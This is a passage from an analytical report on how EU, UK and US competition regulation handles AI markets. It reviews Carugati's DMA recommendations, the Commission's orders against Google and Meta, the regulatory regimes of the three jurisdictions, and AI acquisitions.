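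This outcome matches Carugati's main recommendation. He had argued that AI markets were competitive, but the European Commission mainly argued that the law was too new, as gatekeepers had been fully subject to it for only about two years. A regulator giving that reason could still be quite worried about AI. Many other respondents had also advised against new rules, so the match is not evidence that Carugati influenced the decision.

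The Commission also left itself more room to act than he had recommended. It will consider whether to designate certain AI services as virtual assistants, and whether problems in AI call for targeted changes to the law. The Open Markets Institute still called the review a "missed opportunity", arguing that the DMA's current design severely limits what the Commission can do about AI and cloud.

### Google's Android and search data

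On 27 January 2026, three months before the review came out, the Commission opened two proceedings to specify how Google must meet its existing obligations. The first concerned rival AI services' access to Android, and the second the sharing of Google Search data. Such proceedings can end in a specification decision, which is binding and sets out what a gatekeeper must do to comply, but does not impose a fine or find that the company has broken the law.

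Both proceedings ended on 16 July 2026 with orders against Google, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*. Google must open 11 Android features to competing assistants, according to Sweezy (2026) in *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals*. This is meant to give them the same access to the phone as Gemini, Google's own assistant. The deadline is July 2027 for Android and January 2027 for the search data, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI*.

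Access to the phone matters more as assistants turn into agents. An assistant that only answers questions can work well as an ordinary app, but one that carries out tasks needs access to other apps and phone functions. Android runs on about 60% of smartphones in the EU, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same* (2026). The search data could also help competitors by showing them what people look for and which results they choose.

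The decisions support Carugati's point that the DMA can cover AI without a new category, because Android and Google Search were already designated services and the obligations were already in the law. The decisions fit less well with his claim that the feared problems had not materialised, because the Commission thought rivals needed better access to Android even though several companies were making good AI models.

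### Meta and WhatsApp

The DMA also covers WhatsApp, but its rule on opening the app concerns other messaging services. Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for business customers in a way that shut out rival AI assistants and threatened to leave its own as the only one on the app. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation under ordinary competition law rather than the DMA.

Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission considered the fee too high, and in April 2026 it threatened to order free access. On 9 June it ordered free access through interim measures and gave Meta five working days to comply (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and the Commission could fine Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue for disobeying it.

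In *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Chan (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, justified the order by saying that AI markets were developing exceptionally fast and that companies might have to leave the market before the case was over. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for.

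That objection has some merit, since free access is a stronger remedy than access at a reasonable price. The Commission justified free access as necessary to restore the conditions that applied before the ban, according to MLex's summary of the full decision, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. It also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The first argument would have been stronger before the Android Auto ruling, which made it easier to challenge a refusal of access to a platform built for others to use.

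The Meta case gives Carugati some support on the choice of law. In 2023 he recommended interim measures for imminent risks, and here they produced an order about six months after the investigation opened. The DMA proceedings on Android took roughly as long to reach a decision, but Google then got another year to make the changes. The comparison is a little unfair to the DMA, because Meta only had to restore access it had recently withdrawn, while Google has to rebuild parts of an operating system. The order against Meta is also provisional, and the Commission has no deadline for finishing the investigation.

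## Comparing the EU, UK and US approaches

To regulate the same few companies, the EU applies one list of duties to every gatekeeper, the UK regulator writes rules for one company at a time, and US agencies usually have to sue. According to the G7's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025), most jurisdictions still rely mainly on ordinary competition enforcement, although the EU, the UK, Germany and Japan have added laws for digital markets. Carugati mostly compares the EU with the UK, looking to the UK for better procedures.

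### How each regime reaches a large company

The DMA's duties begin six months after designation, as Cullen International's *How does the new UK regulatory regime for big tech compare* (2024) explains. A gatekeeper can't avoid them by showing that a practice benefits consumers.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a company for strategic market status only if it earns more than £1 billion a year in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, according to Steptoe's *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority demurs from imposing conduct requirements*. If the CMA finds that the company has "substantial, entrenched market power" and a "position of strategic significance" in a particular digital activity, it can give the company that status for five years.

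That status imposes no rules until the CMA writes them separately, as conduct requirements. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* explains that each one must be proportionate and serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Unlike a gatekeeper, the company can defend a practice by pointing to its benefits. The CMA can also order wider changes to fix a competition problem, which could in principle include selling part of the business.

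The CMA gave this status to Google in general search on 10 October 2025, and to Apple and Google for their mobile platforms on 22 October. The CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* describes what the regulator had done since then, as of November 2026. It had imposed three conduct requirements on Google's search business in June and was consulting on a fourth, as well as on rules for phones, including access to the iPhone's contactless-payment chip. In October it had published a proposed decision on whether to designate Microsoft for its business software.

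The United States has a patchwork of federal and state initiatives, according to Mak's *Transatlantic Perspectives on Digital Platform Governance and Competition Policy* (2026). The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over search in October 2020, and the court ordered remedies in September 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Google faces relatively narrow remedies in the US* (2025). Google must share some search data with competitors, and ITIF notes that the court counted AI chatbots among them. In *Comparing the EU DMA to the search query data sharing remedy*, ICLE prefers this order, which the judge capped and tied to proven harm, to the DMA's continuous duty to share search data.

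| | EU: DMA | UK: DMCC Act | US: antitrust law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Size thresholds, or a finding that the service is an important gateway | Turnover threshold, plus findings of market power and strategic significance | A lawsuit over illegal conduct |
| Duties | One list for all gatekeepers | Rules written for each company | Whatever a court orders after a win |
| Speed | Six months from designation | 17 months from the start of the Google search investigation to the first rules | Nearly five years from complaint to remedies in the Google search case |
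| Penalties | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Court-ordered changes, possibly a break-up |
| Room for AI | AI in designated services; a new category needs legislation | Any digital activity that meets the test | Any market where the plaintiff can prove its case |

The UK law is the easiest to apply to a new AI product because it has no fixed list of services. But the CMA has to gather evidence for each designation and then for each rule, so a company can operate for a long time before any of those rules bind it.

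### An example: a phone maker's AI assistant

Suppose a phone maker preinstalls its own AI assistant and prevents rival assistants from responding to voice commands or acting inside other apps. This example is not Carugati's.

In the EU, the rules depend on whether the company is a gatekeeper for its operating system. A gatekeeper may preinstall the assistant, but it must let users remove it and must give rivals access to the same phone functions. Nobody has to prove that the restriction caused harm. The Commission can spell out the details in a specification decision, as it did for Android in July 2026. According to BTW Media, the functions Google must open include voice activation, actions across apps and AI models that run on the phone.

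Even a fixed duty leaves room for dispute. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Google objected that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass hardware safeguards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* finds that the final decision gave Google back some of the control over Android that the April draft had taken away.

If the phone maker is too small to be a gatekeeper, the Commission would have to use ordinary competition law, which can take far longer. The Commission decided its case on Google's older Android practices in 2018, but according to PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* (2026), the EU's top court did not confirm a €4.125 billion fine until 2 July 2026.

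In the UK, the CMA would have to designate the company and then write a rule about assistants. It has already designated Apple, but has so far accepted a voluntary commitment that lets developers request access to iPhone features. On 1 April 2026 it decided not to prioritise formal requirements in the areas that Apple's and Google's commitments covered, according to Digital Policy Alert. Because developers can request access but aren't entitled to it, a rival assistant has less protection on a British iPhone than on an Android phone in the EU. The CMA also found that AI was unlikely to end Apple's or Google's market power on phones within five years, according to SCL's *CMA confirms Apple and Google have strategic market status in mobile platforms*.

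In the US, a rival or the government would have to sue and show that the phone maker had monopoly power and had used it to exclude competitors. US courts seldom force a company to deal with its rivals, and a phone maker with a modest market share would probably win. A rival assistant would therefore get access soonest in the EU. The drawback is that the EU's rule would apply even if the restriction benefited users.

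### Carugati's participative model

Carugati's interest in how regulators and companies settle such details goes back to Bruegel's *A model for a participative approach to digital competition regulation* (2023). Authorities often let a company propose its own way of complying and check it only afterwards. By then, a bad solution may already have hurt the businesses that the rule should help. He wanted those businesses at the table from the start, under four rules:

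- The company and outside parties get equal time and access.
- Everyone proposes concrete solutions, with evidence.
- The regulator publishes a reasoned decision on the proposals, with guidance where needed.
- The company then proposes measures that follow the guidance, and may make them binding.

He uses a Dutch order to illustrate how the regulator should judge a proposal. The order made Apple accept other payment systems in dating apps, and Apple cut its commission from 30% to 27% for developers who used one. No Dutch dating app had switched. A developer who switches saves nothing if processing the payments costs at least 3%.

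Carugati wants the regulator to ask what the rule is for, whether the restriction is necessary, and whether its burden is proportionate. In his example, some commission is necessary because Apple has to fund its app store, but 27% is too much because no sensible developer would switch. Apple would then choose a new fee, since he thinks regulators should not set prices.

This test is practical, but it doesn't fit well with his reading of the law. He argues that the DMA requires gatekeepers to implement measures, not to show that the measures change the market. Yet Apple's fee fails his test because nobody would use the alternative. The regulator might also have to apply the test repeatedly, since Apple could offer 26% next.

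Carugati saw that companies and their rivals would both lobby the regulator. He proposed that the regulator publish who attended closed meetings and what they discussed, and have independent experts check submissions. He called it "naïve" to think that dialogue would always work, and accepted that regulators would need their formal powers when it failed.

The CMA later promised its own "participative approach", according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The UK's new digital markets regime* (2024). The British government had already used the phrase in 2021, so this is not evidence of Carugati's influence. But he was right that much would depend on dialogue. *The Iterative Nature of Digital Regulation* (van den Boom, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) finds that both the EU and the UK regimes work in gradual steps, driven by companies that want to compete.

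### Dialogue or penalties

In his 2025 submission, Carugati urged the Commission to publish timetables with milestones and roadmaps for particular issues, as the CMA does. He also wanted it to explain when it would choose a specification decision over an investigation, and to investigate a gatekeeper only after dialogue had clearly failed. He argued that cooperation would improve compliance and ease tension with the United States.

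His own account of the DMA's first years is less encouraging. Some stakeholders called the dialogue a "black box" because they couldn't tell what the Commission did with their input. Talks over how Google ranks its own services in search had produced no solution after several workshops. Hotels and airlines feared losing traffic to travel comparison sites, and Google had publicly called for an end to the debate. Several investigations the Commission opened in March 2024 were unfinished after 12 months. Carugati calls this a missed legal deadline, though the DMA says only that the Commission shall "endeavour" to finish in that time.

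The search talks ended in a €460 million fine, which the Commission imposed on Google on 23 July 2026 for favouring its own services in search. The same day, it fined Google €430 million for restricting how app developers could point customers to cheaper offers elsewhere (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The decisions came almost 28 months after the investigations opened, and by Carugati's standard the Commission had good reason to end the talks well before then.

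Dialogue did work in other cases. The Commission closed an investigation into Apple's browser choice screen and default settings in April 2025 after Apple improved them. It also took six months to specify how Apple must make its devices work with other companies' products. That case combined discussion with a deadline and a binding decision, which the search talks lacked for two years. The consumer organisation BEUC thinks softer methods are failing. Its *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) concludes that gatekeepers probably still break the law far too often, although the evidence consists of potential breaches that BEUC itself had reported.

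Publishing timetables would take little effort and would make delays visible, but it wouldn't prevent them. The CMA publishes roadmaps, but it was still revising its proposed rule on user choice in search 11 months after designating Google.

Another of Carugati's recommendations works against his own goals. He wants the Commission to stop asking gatekeepers how many outside companies use the opportunities the DMA creates, because the law doesn't require anyone to use them. But he also wants the Commission to consider removing duties that have little measurable impact, and usage figures are among the most obvious ways to measure that impact.

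### National authorities and a client

Carugati also asked the Commission to work more closely with national competition authorities, through staff exchanges, shared information and joint investigations. The DMA lets countries impose further obligations on gatekeepers under their own competition laws. Germany, for example, has required Google to get users' consent before combining data from services that the DMA doesn't cover. Carugati wants national authorities to stay out where the DMA already has clear rules, and asks the Commission to consider barring such national laws altogether. This would spare companies from following different rules in different countries, but it would stop national authorities from stepping in when the Commission is slow.

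One of the complaints he cites about national enforcement came from Amazon, whose pricing practices the German authority was investigating. On the last page of the submission, Carugati discloses that Digital Competition's clients include Amazon, and states that the work was independent and unfunded and that the views are his alone. His advice to limit national rules had scholarly support from a CERRE paper that makes similar proposals. But Amazon stood to gain from that advice, from his preference for dialogue over fines, and from his caution about designating cloud and model-as-a-service providers. The disclosure is relevant to judging these recommendations and would have been more useful on the first page.

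### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

Carugati argues that the DMA may put American companies at a disadvantage against similar European or Chinese ones. Six of the seven gatekeepers are American, as the Italian institute IAI also notes in a 2026 brief. He objects that legislators set the DMA's thresholds politically, without a strong enough economic justification. In support, he quotes the head of Belgium's competition authority, who said that national platforms can have market power much like a gatekeeper's. The Commission replies that the law applies regardless of nationality.

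ITIF, his former employer, is more critical of the law. Its *Comments to the European Commission for Its First Review* (2025) calls both the law's intent and its effects discriminatory, and argues that the drafters designed the thresholds to catch the five largest American technology companies. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) recommends trade retaliation as a last resort. Carugati proposes a milder remedy, in which the Commission would consider investigating European and Chinese companies that resemble the current gatekeepers.

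That is a reasonable request, but he doesn't name a company that the Commission has wrongly left out. His annex also contains evidence against bias. The Commission designated China's ByteDance, and it declined to designate Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services, and Elon Musk's X. The UK's thresholds also rule out most British and European companies, according to Steptoe, and the first companies the CMA designated were all American. A simpler explanation is that American companies own most of the largest platforms. This doesn't justify the exact thresholds, but it makes the number of American gatekeepers weak evidence of discrimination.

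Carugati also suspected that American pressure was affecting enforcement, and Küsters's *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* offers some support for this. After President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, overall DMA activity rose by 18% but formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%. Records of stakeholder workshops dropped from 12 to 4, so the Commission doesn't seem to have replaced penalties with the open dialogue that Carugati wanted. The figures can't establish what caused these changes, and the four decisions against Google in July 2026 make it hard to argue that the Commission had given up on enforcement.

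### AI mergers and call-in powers

Designated gatekeepers have to report their planned acquisitions in the digital sector, but the Commission can review a deal only under separate merger rules. Carugati's annex lists 28 reported deals, compared with 25 in his text, and several of the targets were AI companies. Only Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard went through EU merger review.

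Microsoft's 2024 deal with the AI startup Inflection, in which it hired most of the staff and licensed the technology, shows how the three approaches differ. The deal met no national merger thresholds in the EU, so several EU countries asked the Commission to examine it. In September 2024 the EU's top court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that countries cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves. The countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter. The UK's CMA, which has more flexible merger rules, reviewed the deal and cleared it. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission ordered large technology companies and AI developers to hand over information about their partnerships as part of an inquiry.

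A call-in power like the one France considered is one way around the Illumina ruling. Italy used its power when Nvidia bought Run:ai, whose software helps companies share AI chips among tasks. It referred the deal to the Commission, which approved it in December 2024. Nvidia still challenged the referral in court, arguing among other things that it violated legal certainty. Under such powers, a company may not know whether it needs approval until after it has agreed to a deal. Carugati takes this concern seriously and points out that the Commission itself had acknowledged the uncertainty.

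Carugati therefore advises the Commission to find out first why national authorities refer so few deals, and to publish their reasons next to each reported acquisition. In his view, it should consult on new powers only if this reveals a persistent problem. He opposes making gatekeepers notify every deal for approval, arguing that most of their acquisitions have raised no substantive competition issues. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because EU merger officials reviewed only one of the deals on his list.

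Minority investments are even harder to catch. The French competition authority has proposed that gatekeepers also report minority stakes they hold in the same sector as a company they are buying, and Carugati notes that the Commission could require this without new legislation. A Commission official has already singled out Meta's investment in the AI data company Scale AI, according to Espinoza, Connor and colleagues in *The European Antitrust Agenda*. Better reports would help the Commission see such ties, but it would still need the power to review them.
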